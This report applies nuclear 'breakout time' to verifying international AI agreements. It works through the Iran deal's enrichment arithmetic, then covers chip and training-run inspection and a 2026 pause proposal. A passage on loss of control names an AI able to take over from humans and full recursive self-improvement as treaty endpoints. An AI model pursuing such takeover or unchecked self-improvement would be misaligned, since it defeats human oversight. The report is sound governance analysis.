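# Breakout time as a measure for comparing ways to verify AI agreements

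## What breakout time measures and what an AI agreement would verify

Breakout time is how long a party that breaks an agreement would need to reach the dangerous capability the agreement is meant to prevent. The term comes from efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, where it usually means the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It became widely known through the 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief. Negotiators designed the deal to keep Iran's breakout time at about one year. Writers on AI policy have since begun to apply the measure to possible agreements to limit or pause the development of advanced AI.

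An AI agreement needs verification, which gives each party more confidence that the others are keeping their commitments (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*). *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods, from satellite images to inspections of chip factories. Under one design, inspectors could count AI chips, the specialised processors on which companies train and run large models. Under another, they could audit training runs, the long computations in which a model learns from data. The count produces a number of chips and the audit a number of arithmetic operations, and a government cannot tell from those two figures which design would protect it better. Every violation takes time, wherever it starts, and every method of inspection leaves some of that time for a response, so the government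 can compare the designs by how many days they leave.

### Three choices behind one number

To state a breakout time, an analyst has to choose when the count starts, what endpoint it runs to, and what resources to assume the violator has. The endpoint is the capability the agreement exists to prevent. Nuclear analysts have made these choices differently.

*How Close Is Iran to the Bomb* (Samore 2022) counts breakout time from when a state begins to produce weapons-grade uranium until it has about 25 kilograms, enough for one device. This excludes the years spent building enrichment plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, uses a related measure called conversion time, the time a state needs to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. The agency assumes that the state already has all the necessary facilities, has tested its processes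 and has finished the non-nuclear parts. It estimates 7 to 10 days for highly enriched uranium metal and 3 to 12 months for uranium enriched to less than 20%.

Breakout time also depends on the chosen endpoint, because a state with 25 kilograms of uranium must take further steps to make a weapon. US intelligence agencies estimated in 2015 that Iran would need about a year for those steps, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), though they assumed that Iran could take them while it was still enriching uranium. The International Crisis Group pointed out that a state would need several times as long for a small arsenal as for one bomb. Among resources, Samore treats the combined power of the centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) and the enrichment level of the starting stock as the main factors. He compares estimating breakout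 time to guessing an athlete's time in a race the athlete has never run.

A hypothetical example shows how much the same choices can change a breakout time for AI. An agreement prohibits any model able to design a pandemic virus, and training such a model takes 1.8 million chip-days (a chip-day is the work one chip does in a day). A state with 20,000 chips can finish the training in 90 days. It also needs 60 days before training to prepare data and code, and 30 days after it to refine the model until it works reliably.

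| Count starts when | Count stops when | Chips | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| training begins | training ends | 20,000 | 90 days |
| preparation begins | training ends | 20,000 | 150 days |
| training begins | the model works reliably | 20,000 | 120 days |
| training begins | training ends | 60,000 | 30 days |
| preparation begins | the model works reliably | 60,000 | 120 days |

Two analysts could both report 120 days here even if one assumes three times as many chips as the other and starts the count two months earlier. For comparing agreements, it makes sense to start the count when the violation begins, because that is when the other parties first have a chance to notice something. If the agreement prohibits the preparation as well as the training, the count should include the 60 days of preparation.

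### Detection, response and the margin

A long breakout time is worth having only if the other parties can use it. Jon Wolfsthal, who served on the US National Security Council under President Obama, wrote that the one-year goal was there to leave time for an international response, as the Congressional Research Service reports. Two further quantities therefore come into the reckoning. Detection time is the time from the start of a violation until the other parties know of it. Response time is the time they need, once they know, to act with effect. What remains is the margin:

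margin = breakout time − detection time − response time

The agreement protects its parties only while the margin is positive. (The IAEA's current glossary has "detection time" in another sense, for the time that inspectors have available.)

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) applied this reasoning to nuclear inspections a decade before the Iran deal. The IAEA aimed to detect a diversion of unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month, but it estimated that turning such metal into bomb parts would take only 7 to 10 days. If detection took the full month, the parts would be finished about three weeks before the diversion was detected, and any response would come later still. Cochran considered even a month too short for diplomacy, since the agency's staff would still have to report to its board and the board to the UN Security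 Council.

Ranking two designs by margin can also reverse their ranking by breakout time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the other parties need four months to respond under either the chip count or the training audit. Under the chip count, the violation starts when a state removes chips from a declared warehouse. The state must then build a hidden site and train a model there, and it reaches the endpoint after 12 months. Inspectors count the stock every nine months, so in the worst case they learn of the removal after nine months, and the margin is 12 − 9 − 4 = −1 month. Under the training audit, the violation starts when the state begins a prohibited run on its declared chips, and it reaches the endpoint after six months. Auditors check the records every month, so the worst-case margin is 6 − 1 − 4 = +1 month. Only the audit gives the parties enough time to respond, although the chip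 count has twice the breakout time. If inspectors counted the stock every three months, the chip count's margin would rise to five months and it would be the better design.

That comparison assumes the violator stays on the route that inspectors are watching. If the training audit were the only check, a state could move its chips and train elsewhere, and nobody auditing the declared sites would see the run. The protection an agreement gives is therefore limited by the smallest margin on any route open to the violator. The IAEA plans its inspections on a similar principle. It identifies the plausible "acquisition paths", the sequences of steps by which a state could obtain material for a weapon, without judging whether the state intends to follow any of them. Detection on each path has to be likely as well as quick. Wasil and colleagues ask for warning that is both "early and reliable", and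 a method that catches half of all violations within a week leaves no margin for the other half.

### Declared sites and sneak-out

In the narrow sense, a breakout is a race to the endpoint at declared sites, in view of inspectors. A sneak-out takes place at hidden sites. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* uses "sneak-out" for a bomb programme in secret, undeclared facilities, which US intelligence agencies considered Iran's likelier choice. The one-year figure, the best-known breakout time, is instead based on Iran using its declared plants, the route those agencies thought less likely.

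Samore explains that a violator would prefer to hide because inspectors would soon notice a declared plant making weapons-grade uranium, and sanctions or an attack could follow before the state had a bomb. Hiding is slow, however. Around 1999 Iran's leaders approved a secret plan to make five weapons by 2004, with an enrichment plant in tunnels under a mountain near Qom, but leaks and espionage exposed it. Samore expects that foreign intelligence services would very probably discover a new secret plant during the years it took to build. A secret effort, or "sneak-out", may therefore have a longer breakout time than a dash at declared sites and still leave a smaller margin, if detection comes late enough. He also describes a "creep-out", in which a state shortens its breakout time in full view of inspectors by expanding capacity at declared sites in steps too small to provoke a strong reaction.

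For AI, detection depends heavily on the size of the hidden site. *Is a pause enforceable*, a 2026 summary of research on detecting hidden chips, puts the smallest detectable site at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips) if the violator doesn't actively conceal it. Concealment may raise this threshold. In the invented example above, a state that trained its model on 9,000 H100s would need 200 days instead of 90, more than doubling its breakout time, but it might finish before anyone knew, which would leave no margin.

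### Seven stages that inspectors could watch

AI development runs through a series of stages, and a violation can begin at any of them.

Chip manufacture comes first and is unusually concentrated. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines required for the most advanced chips. ASML produces about 60 of them a year, at $200 million to $400 million each. Inspectors could track those machines and count the chips that the plants produce.

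The chip stock is all existing chips, wherever they are. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that governments declare their chips and that inspectors count them and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Chips could also prove their location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each answer limits how far the chip can be from the server. This fails if someone extracts the secret key that the chip uses to sign its answers.

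Data centres, the buildings that house the chips, use a lot of power and give off heat, so satellites and electricity records can reveal large ones, though a violator could build underground or pump the heat into a lake. Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips to work better than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many small sites.

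Research and algorithms leave the least physical evidence. Algorithmic progress, the development of better methods, reduces the amount of computation (compute) that a given capability requires. Inspectors would have to track it mostly through staff interviews, audits of documents and code, and whistleblowers.

An agreement can cap the size of a training run, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation). Scher and Thiergart describe how a data centre could keep a log of its work, let a verifier repeat a sample of it on computers that both sides trust, and then show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a prohibited run. Inspectors could also limit how much data can pass between groups of chips, leaving enough to answer users' questions but too little to train a large model jointly.

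A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. They are stored in a file that a thief could copy. Inspectors could check the security around that file, or test the model inside protected hardware that confirms they are testing the right one. Once a developer has published the weights of an open-weight model, inspection can no longer keep others from copying them.

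Deployment is the use of a finished model, by the public or inside the company that built it. To monitor deployment, a verifier would have to know about every running copy of the model, which Scher and Thiergart consider difficult. They propose keeping the model's weights inside a data centre and monitoring that data centre closely.

### Three treaty aims and their endpoints

Which of these stages inspectors should prioritize depends on the agreement's purpose. Wasil and colleagues name misuse, loss of control and racing between nations among the dangers that could lead states to an agreement, and each implies a different endpoint.

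If the aim is to prevent misuse, breakout time ends when someone willing to do mass harm has a model that makes it possible. *AI breakout time* gives pandemics and biological or chemical attacks as examples of such harm. If a dangerous model already exists, a violator may only need to steal its weights rather than train one, and the breakout time may be a matter of days.

If the aim is to prevent loss of control, the endpoint is an AI system that could take over from humans on its own. Waiting to observe that would be unsafe, so the post uses an earlier endpoint, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human help. This makes the breakout time shorter and the estimate more cautious. The post assumes that the violator is a skilled team with ample resources, starting from the most capable models that the agreement still permits.

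An agreement meant to keep rivals from racing needs a different endpoint for breakout time, a lead over the other parties, because the parties fear falling behind. Wasil and colleagues want detection to come before a nation gains "any meaningful unauthorized advantage". Breakout time then depends on how advanced the other parties are. If all parties have stopped at the same level, a single model somewhat above that level may be enough for a lead, even if the model is harmless in itself.

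### AI agreements in force

No AI agreement in force uses breakout time. The existing agreements also provide little basis for using it, because breakout time is counted up to a prohibited capability. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported the White House's announcement in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' texts, which refer to exchanging views on risks and benefits. In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks contains the agreement.

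The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September covers internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (*Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci*, 2026). The Council of Europe's AI convention, a binding treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, needs five ratifications to enter into force. By September 2026 only the European Union had deposited one, according to the Hungarian outlet Portfolio (*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb*, 2026).

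The cases for studying breakout time are therefore one historical agreement (the Iran deal), three proposals and one model. The proposals are the LessWrong post, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that would cap training compute, and AI 2040, a pause plan that has to account for a hidden project. The model describes a pause during which the time left to respond shrinks.

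## The Iran nuclear deal: how one year was calculated

Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) in 2015 with the United States, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the European Union, and it took effect in January 2016. The deal limits Iran's centrifuges, enriched uranium and level of enrichment. It does not explicitly require a one-year breakout time, as the Congressional Research Service notes, but the one-year figure can be calculated from those limits using a few published numbers.

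### Enrichment and separative work

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235 (U-235), an isotope, or form of the element, that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Enrichment raises the share of U-235, typically to less than 5% for power reactor fuel and to about 90% for weapons.

Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, which spin a gas called uranium hexafluoride (UF6) at high speed. The heavier molecules gather towards the outer wall, and the gas nearer the centre becomes slightly richer in U-235. One machine changes the mixture very little, so operators connect about 170 machines in a cascade and pass the gas from one to the next. A cascade divides its input, the feed, into a product that is richer in U-235 and a remainder, the tails, that is poorer. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU):

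SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

P, T and F are the kilograms of uranium in the product, the tails and the feed, and p, t and f are their shares of U-235. The function V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either direction, so the formula measures how much sorting the machines have done. Each type of centrifuge can do a certain number of SWU in a year, so dividing the work by the yearly capacity of all the machines gives the time the enrichment takes.

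Most of the enrichment work is done at low enrichment levels. The table shows the stages of enriching 25 kg of U-235 from natural uranium to weapons grade, with tails that contain 0.3% U-235.

| Enriched to | Uranium containing 25 kg of U-235 | Work done so far | Share of all the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | 681 kg | 3,172 SWU | 59% |
| 20% | 125 kg | 4,789 SWU | 89% |
| 60% | 42 kg | 5,225 SWU | 97% |
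| 90% | 28 kg | 5,359 SWU | 100% |

The centrifuges start with about 6,060 kg of natural uranium. Once the uranium is enriched to 3.67%, only 681 kg is left to process, and at 20% only 125 kg. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) likewise estimates that about 90% of the total work is done by the 20% level. Uranium enriched to 20% is therefore much closer to a bomb than the percentage suggests.

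### From the deal's limits to one year

Three limits in the deal's nuclear commitments matter most for the calculation (*Annex I*, published by the EU's diplomatic service, EEAS). For 10 years, Iran could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its first model, the IR-1. For 15 years, it could enrich to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of UF6 at that level.

Breakout time is measured up to the production of one "significant quantity", which the IAEA defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kg of U-235, or about 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. Producing this from natural uranium takes 5,359 separative work units (SWU).

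Iran could use its permitted stock of enriched uranium as well as natural uranium. Of the 300 kg of UF6 in the stock, 202.8 kg is uranium and the rest is fluorine. Enriching each kilogram of that uranium to 3.67% took 4.656 SWU, so using the stock reduces the work needed by 944 SWU, to 4,415 SWU.

If each IR-1 does 0.9 SWU a year, 5,060 machines do 4,554 SWU a year. Iran would then need 4,415 ÷ 4,554 = 0.97 years, or 11.6 months.

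The formula assumes ideal cascades. Real ones waste some work, and operators need time to rearrange them for higher enrichment, so an actual breakout would take longer than the calculated 11.6 months, which is consistent with the official "one year". More detailed estimates correct for these effects. Albright and Burkhard's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* adjusts a calculation for near-ideal cascades using computer simulations and operating data from Iran's centrifuges.

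Some inputs affect the result more than others. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time while keeping the deal's limits.

| Input changed | Breakout time |
|---|---|
| None | 11.6 months |
| 1.0 SWU a year per machine | 10.5 months |
| 0.75 SWU a year per machine | 14.0 months |
| 0.66 SWU a year per machine | 15.9 months |
| Tails at 0.4% | 10.4 months |
| Endpoint of 25 kg of 90% uranium (22.5 kg of U-235) | 10.2 months |
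| Endpoint of 16 kg of 90% uranium | 5.6 months |

Iran and the United States disagreed about how much enrichment work an IR-1 centrifuge could do. According to the Washington Institute, a US think tank, the United States assumed 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year per machine and Iran 0.66. A 2015 fact sheet from the institute gave 0.75 to 1 SWU for the installed machines. Iran's figure would have made the deal look safer, with a breakout time of almost 16 months, so the US assumption was more cautious. The Arms Control Association says that inspectors' reports over more than a decade had established the IR-1's output fairly well, and that the United States reportedly ran its own cascade of IR-1s to test its assumptions.

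The violator chooses how much U-235 to leave in the tails, the depleted uranium left over from enrichment. Leaving more would save Iran enrichment work, but at 0.4% it would need about a third more natural uranium, and breakout would be only about a month shorter.

The endpoint, meaning the amount of uranium assumed to be enough for a weapon, matters far more. Analysts often use 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium, as Albright and Burkhard do, but the IAEA's "significant quantity" is 25 kg of U-235, which adds more than a month. Cochran considered the IAEA's quantity about eight times too high. His table lists 16 kg of highly enriched uranium for a 20-kiloton weapon even if the builder has low technical skill. If that is right, the one-year estimate falls by about half. The Arms Control Association replies that Iran has never built or tested a device and would probably need the full significant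 quantity or more, because manufacturing wastes some material, but neither side can test its figure on Iran.

### How many months each limit bought

Before the deal, Iran had 18,458 IR-1s installed, of which about 10,180 were running, according to FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015). It also had a much larger stock of enriched uranium, 12,000 kg at various levels, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). The table relaxes the deal's limits in turn and keeps 0.9 SWU per machine.

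| Limits | Work needed | Capacity a year | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All limits in place | 4,415 SWU | 4,554 SWU | 11.6 months |
| 1,044 more IR-1s enrich at Fordow | 4,415 SWU | 5,494 SWU | 9.6 months |
| 10,180 IR-1s run | 4,415 SWU | 9,162 SWU | 5.8 months |
| No limit on the stock of 3.67% uranium | 1,457 SWU | 4,554 SWU | 3.8 months |
| 300 kg of UF6 at 20% in place of 3.67% | 215 SWU | 4,554 SWU | 17 days |
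| 10,180 IR-1s run and no stock limit | 1,457 SWU | 9,162 SWU | 1.9 months |

If its stock of low-enriched uranium were unlimited, Iran could use about 838 kg of uranium at 3.67% (some 1,240 kg of UF6, four times the limit) and discard tails as rich as natural uranium. This would cut the enrichment work by two-thirds, and even more feed would cut it further. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* lists two times for 5,060 centrifuges, one year and 2.9 months. The shorter time is about what the formula gives for a large stock of low-enriched uranium.

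The cap on machines halved Iran's capacity and the limit on the stock tripled the work, so together they multiplied the breakout time by six, from 1.9 months to 11.6. The cap alone would have added less than two months and the stock limit alone about four, but together they added almost ten. The number of months a provision adds therefore depends on which other limits hold.

At Fordow, the once-secret plant near Qom, the deal let Iran keep up to 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges but banned uranium enrichment for 15 years. If those centrifuges had also enriched uranium, Iran's breakout time would have been two months shorter.

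The cap on enrichment level lengthened breakout time the most. If the permitted 300 kg had been enriched to 20%, Iran could have reached the endpoint in about 17 days of machine time without new centrifuges. Under the interim agreement of 2013, Iran had already stopped enriching to 20% and had diluted or converted its existing 20% stock.

To keep the one-year estimate valid, the deal also required Iran to store its surplus centrifuges at Natanz, its main enrichment site, under continuous IAEA monitoring, and to limit its work on more advanced models. The estimate did not include plutonium, the other bomb material, because the reactor at Arak that would have produced it was unfinished. The deal still required Iran to fill the openings of the reactor's core vessel with concrete, rebuild the reactor to a new design and send its spent fuel abroad. For 15 years, it also barred Iran from extracting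 plutonium from spent fuel.

### The official estimates since 2013

The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* puts Iran's breakout time before the deal at two to three months. The calculation above gives 1.9 months for the machines that were running, with no allowance for start-up. Under the deal the official estimate was one year, and Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, gave a similar assessment in January 2019.

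President Trump ended US participation in the deal in May 2018, and from 2019 Iran exceeded the deal's limits step by step. In April 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60%. Officials' and analysts' estimates of Iran's breakout time fell quickly.

| Date | Source | Time to one bomb's worth of uranium |
|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | US officials | 2 to 3 months |
| Under the deal | US officials | 1 year |
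| February 2020 | Albright and Burkhard | 3.8 months (range 3.1 to 4.6) |
| June 2020 | Arms Control Association | 3 to 6 months |
| March 2022 | US State Department official | as little as 1 week |
| May 2025 | US Defense Intelligence Agency | probably less than 1 week |

The last two estimates are in the Congressional Research Service's October 2026 update. In between, International Business Times' *Iran Can Make Material For One Nuclear Bomb In Just 12 Days* reported that Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's top policy official, had told lawmakers Iran needed about 12 days.

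The formula shows why breakout time fell to days. About 49 kg of uranium enriched to 60% needs only 62 more SWU to yield a significant quantity. Even the 5,060 IR-1s that the deal allowed could do this in five days, and by then Iran had more and better centrifuges. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* estimated that Iran's installed centrifuges could turn its 60% stock into fuel for five to eight weapons within two weeks.

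Iran's new knowledge also made the original year hard to restore. State Department officials said that a return to the deal would have lengthened the breakout time, but not to a full year, because Iran had learned to run more advanced centrifuges. JINSA's *Iran's Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0* (2022), from a think tank critical of the deal, estimated a breakout time of 4.8 to 6.5 months if Iran could keep its advanced machines in storage. CSIS's *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* had raised the same concern about experience with 60% enrichment. Inspectors can verify that a state has shipped out uranium or dismantled a cascade, but neither step removes what its engineers have learned.

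In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and they attacked again in the war that began in February 2026. No reliable breakout estimate is possible now because the main inputs are unknown. In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's highly enriched uranium more than a year earlier and could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Inspectors cannot verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of material enriched to up to 60%, or find 8,599.6 kg of lower-enriched material. In the three months before the report they visited only the Bushehr power plant. They have never inspected an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned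 about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

US and Iranian officials said in 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment, and Iran's foreign minister said the enriched uranium lay under rubble. In October the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. But a violator with the 60% stock would not need to rebuild them. A single hidden cascade of 170 IR-1s could provide the 62 SWU in about five months, and five cascades could do so in about one.

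### Stored centrifuges

The sharpest dispute over the one-year figure concerned the thousands of centrifuges that Iran could keep in storage. In June 2015 Alan Kuperman, a political scientist at the University of Texas, argued in the *New York Times* that the real breakout time would be about three months. Graham Allison and Gary Samore replied for the Belfer Center at Harvard and gave his article a mock prize for confusing the public debate. In a response that the Belfer Center also published, Kuperman agreed that the government's assumptions gave about a year, but he rejected the assumptions that Iran would use only some 5,000 centrifuges, start with no more than 300 kg of low-enriched material, and need a full significant quantity.

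Brookings' *Iranian Breakout Timelines in a Comprehensive Deal* agrees with Kuperman that Iran would bring stored machines back, but says that installing, balancing and starting thousands of centrifuges would take considerable time. Breakout time therefore depends on how fast Iran could do this. If it added two cascades of IR-1s a month to the permitted 5,060, the calculation above would give about 9 months instead of 11.6. A month-by-month calculation in strategicsimplicity's *Coming Up Short* gives a similar result, with Iran collecting enough 3.67% uranium after seven months and needing just under two more to reach 90%. At one cascade a week, breakout would take 7.5 months.

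Kuperman's estimate of three months requires Iran to reinstall everything about as fast as it claimed it could. Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, warned that the country could do so within 45 days, and a policy brief from the Belfer Center called this plausible. At that speed, breakout would take about 3.7 months.

The record since 2018 partly supports the critics. The Institute for Science and International Security's *The Nuclear Deal in Charts, Assuming a Revived Nuclear Deal* puts the breakout time in 2016–2019 at eight months, assuming Iran would have reinstalled about 1,000 stored IR-2m centrifuges, a more advanced type. US Department of Energy officials had assumed in 2015 that Iran would leave them in storage. Iran reinstalled them fairly quickly after the US withdrawal, and the institute now assumes a pace of one cascade a week. The official estimate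 of one year was therefore perhaps four months too long. But cameras and seals covered the stored centrifuges, and inspectors could enter the Natanz buildings daily, so they would have noticed the reinstallation at once. The other parties would still have had most of the eight months to respond.

### Weapon-building, secret sites and expiry

The one-year figure leaves out the later steps, in which Iran would turn the gas into metal, shape a core, assemble it with explosives and fit the weapon to a missile. Estimates of how long these steps take differ widely. A State Department official said about a year in 2022, and General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, said "several months" in 2023. A leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 estimated six months for the uranium and about two years for a bomb. The Arms Control Association complains that people who mistake breakout time for the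 time to build a bomb think the danger is nearer than it is, and may use the shorter time to justify a military strike.

There is still a good reason to stop the count early. Enrichment takes place in large plants where inspectors can measure it, while the later steps are easier to hide, as the Association acknowledges. Once 28 kg of weapons-grade uranium has left a declared plant, other governments may be unable to find it. The deal did prohibit several activities useful for weapon design, such as simulating nuclear explosions on computers, but it included no estimate of how much time this added.

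A more serious gap is that the one-year estimate covers only declared plants, not secret ones. For this reason, the Congressional Research Service concludes that the estimate "did not completely measure" Iran's potential to produce weapons. A hidden centrifuge plant can be small. Marvin Miller, whom Cochran quotes, calculated that a plant able to make 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium a year might occupy about 500 square metres and use less than 100 kilowatts of power. He assumed a more advanced centrifuge than the IR-1.

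The deal addressed the risk of a hidden plant by monitoring the materials and parts one would need. Inspectors could monitor uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows for 20. Natanz was to be Iran's only enrichment site for 15 years. If the IAEA suspected an undeclared site, Iran and the agency had 14 days to settle the request for access, a commission of the parties had up to 7 days to advise, and Iran had 3 more to comply. The procedure could take 24 days in all, and it began only after the agency had become suspicious and asked for access. US and IAEA officials said they were confident of detecting a secret effort. These measures could shorten detection time a great deal, but nobody estimated by how many months, so the one-year figure did not include them.

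The one-year breakout time was also temporary, because the limits on enrichment capacity were due to begin expiring in January 2026. Using Iran's confidential plan for expanding enrichment, obtained by the Associated Press, the Institute for Science and International Security (2016) calculated that breakout time would fall to four months by year 13 of the deal. With the stock limit still in force, four months implies a capacity of about 13,200 SWU a year, almost three times what the deal initially allowed. Whether four months is too short depends on the threshold. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* assumed that Iran would need a breakout time of four weeks or less to gain a weapons capability, which would take about 57,000 SWU a year with the stock still at 300 kg.

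Breakout time is also limited because it measures capacity, not intent. Between 2019 and 2020, Iran's estimated breakout time shrank from a year to a few months, yet the State Department judged that Iran was not working on a weapon. Iran announced its violations to the IAEA in advance and said it would reverse them if it got sanctions relief. The Arms Control Association therefore recommends pairing technical limits with measures that address why a government might want a bomb.

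### Why negotiators used one number

Breakout time gave negotiators a common measure for trading limits on centrifuges, uranium stocks and enrichment levels against each other. For example, to keep breakout time at 11.6 months, each additional 100 kg of UF6 that Iran was allowed to hold would have required removing about 360 IR-1 centrifuges. If Iran had given up its whole stock, it could have run about 6,140 IR-1s with the same breakout time. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that the concept was "a useful metric to help quantify" US goals and helped to structure the talks on enrichment. The inputs were largely unclassified, so outside experts could check the result and dispute particular assumptions, as Kuperman and his critics did.

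A single number was also useful politically. Members of Congress judged the deal largely by its breakout time. Supporters presented 12 months as time to respond to a violation, and critics objected that the deal achieved "only" 12 months and only for a decade. But debate concentrated on the figure negotiators could calculate, which left out secret sites.

The calculation worked because enrichment is a well-understood physical process. Enriching a kilogram of uranium to a given level always takes the same amount of work. Inspectors could count the centrifuges, and centrifuges do not design better centrifuges, whereas AI systems may help design better AI.

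### Conversion times and inspection schedules

In 1977, long before the Iran deal, an IAEA advisory group of safeguards experts proposed numerical goals for how much missing material inspectors should be able to detect, and how soon. According to Cochran, the group called its numbers provisional guidelines and the agency accepted them as such, but they later became part of its standard glossary.

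The IAEA sorts nuclear material into classes by how much processing it still needs. Each class has its own conversion time, and the agency's 2001 glossary sets a detection goal that roughly corresponds to that time.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of U-235 | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
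| Their unirradiated compounds and mixtures | the same | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | the same | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of U-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The detection goals determine how often inspectors visit. To detect a sudden removal of plutonium within a month, inspectors have to check it about every month. They can check spent reactor fuel every three months and low-enriched uranium once a year. They check material more often the closer it is to a weapon, and the same principle could apply to the stages of AI development. The agency accepted longer intervals in countries where it had concluded there was no undeclared nuclear activity.

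Inspectors can visit a plant and still miss a diversion. When they compare the plant's records with their own measurements, they plan their samples to give a chosen probability of finding one. The 2001 glossary defines a "high" probability as 90% and a "low" one as 20%. At the low level, this check alone would miss four diversions out of five. Cochran adds that inspections were less frequent than the goals required because of limited resources and resistance from member states.

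He also argued that conversion time depends on the state as well as the material. The IAEA allows one to three months for spent fuel because a state must first extract the plutonium chemically. A state that already runs a plant for this can divert plutonium after extraction, so Cochran would give it the one to three weeks that apply to compounds. A state without a plant might build one quickly. He cited an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study that estimated it would take four to six months to build a crude plant and about another week to extract the first 10 kg of plutonium.

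Breakout time for uranium accounts for more of a state's circumstances than the IAEA's conversion time does. The IAEA gives uranium enriched below 20% the same conversion time whether a state has 300 kg or 12,000 kg, and however many centrifuges it has. The Iran calculation includes both quantities, which made the difference between two months and a year, but it needs far more information about the country.

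Iran's missing uranium is enriched to 60%, which puts it in the class that inspectors should check every month. They have been unable to do so since June 2025.

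## A 2026 proposal to set an AI pause by breakout time

The September 2026 LessWrong post applies the Iran deal's method to a pause in AI development. Its author wrote it quickly, to publish before that month's summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, and warns that it is probably underspecified in places. Its main proposal is to permit AI only up to a level from which a skilled team with ample resources would still need a set amount of time to build something gravely dangerous.

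Governments could instead freeze every company at its present level, ban models above a named dangerous capability, or cap the chips one organisation may hold. The author considers these simpler limits worse because current models already help researchers build their successors, for example by improving training pipelines. Each better model therefore shortens the remaining path, and the author expects the last fifth of the way to danger to take less time than the fifth before it. A model 80% of the way there may be harmless in itself and still leave inspectors too little time.

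As an invented example, suppose that a team needs 18 months to go from 60% to 80% and another nine to reach 100%, and that the other parties need a total of 12 months to detect a violation and respond. If the agreement permits models up to the 80% level, breakout takes nine months and the margin is −3 months. If it permits them only up to 60%, breakout takes 27 months and the margin is +15 months.

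The proposal's two endpoints are full recursive self-improvement and help with biological attacks, such as the release of a new virus, and the agreement has to be built around whichever is closer. The same limits may also affect the two differently. A model that can improve itself may require a great deal of computation, while an existing model might need only a little further training to help with a virus. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, warn that if so little training is enough, other nations could find it very difficult to get early warning. In that case, a limit on chips would lengthen the breakout time for self-improvement much more than the breakout time for help with biological attacks.

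### Why two to three years

The author wants a breakout time of at least two to three years, although the Iran deal aimed for one. Because the true figure is uncertain, the author would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one year and get four months. The author wants to be confident of at least a year so that slow institutions have time to act. The author calls this one-year minimum "somewhat arbitrary" and defends it mainly by noting that many organisations hold their top-level meetings once a year.

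Both of the author's examples involve an error of a factor of three. With an error that large, only the upper end of the target is safe, because an estimate of two years could mean a true breakout time of eight months. If detection took six months and response took four, a true breakout time of one year would leave a margin of two months, but eight months would be two months too short.

The Carnegie Endowment (2021) described the Iran deal's value as "at least one year's warning". This assumes that inspectors would notice a violation at once, as they probably would have at Iran's declared plants. The post gives no separate figure for how long it would take to detect a violation of an AI agreement, so it is unclear how much of the two to three years would be left for a response.

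### Trading model level against chips

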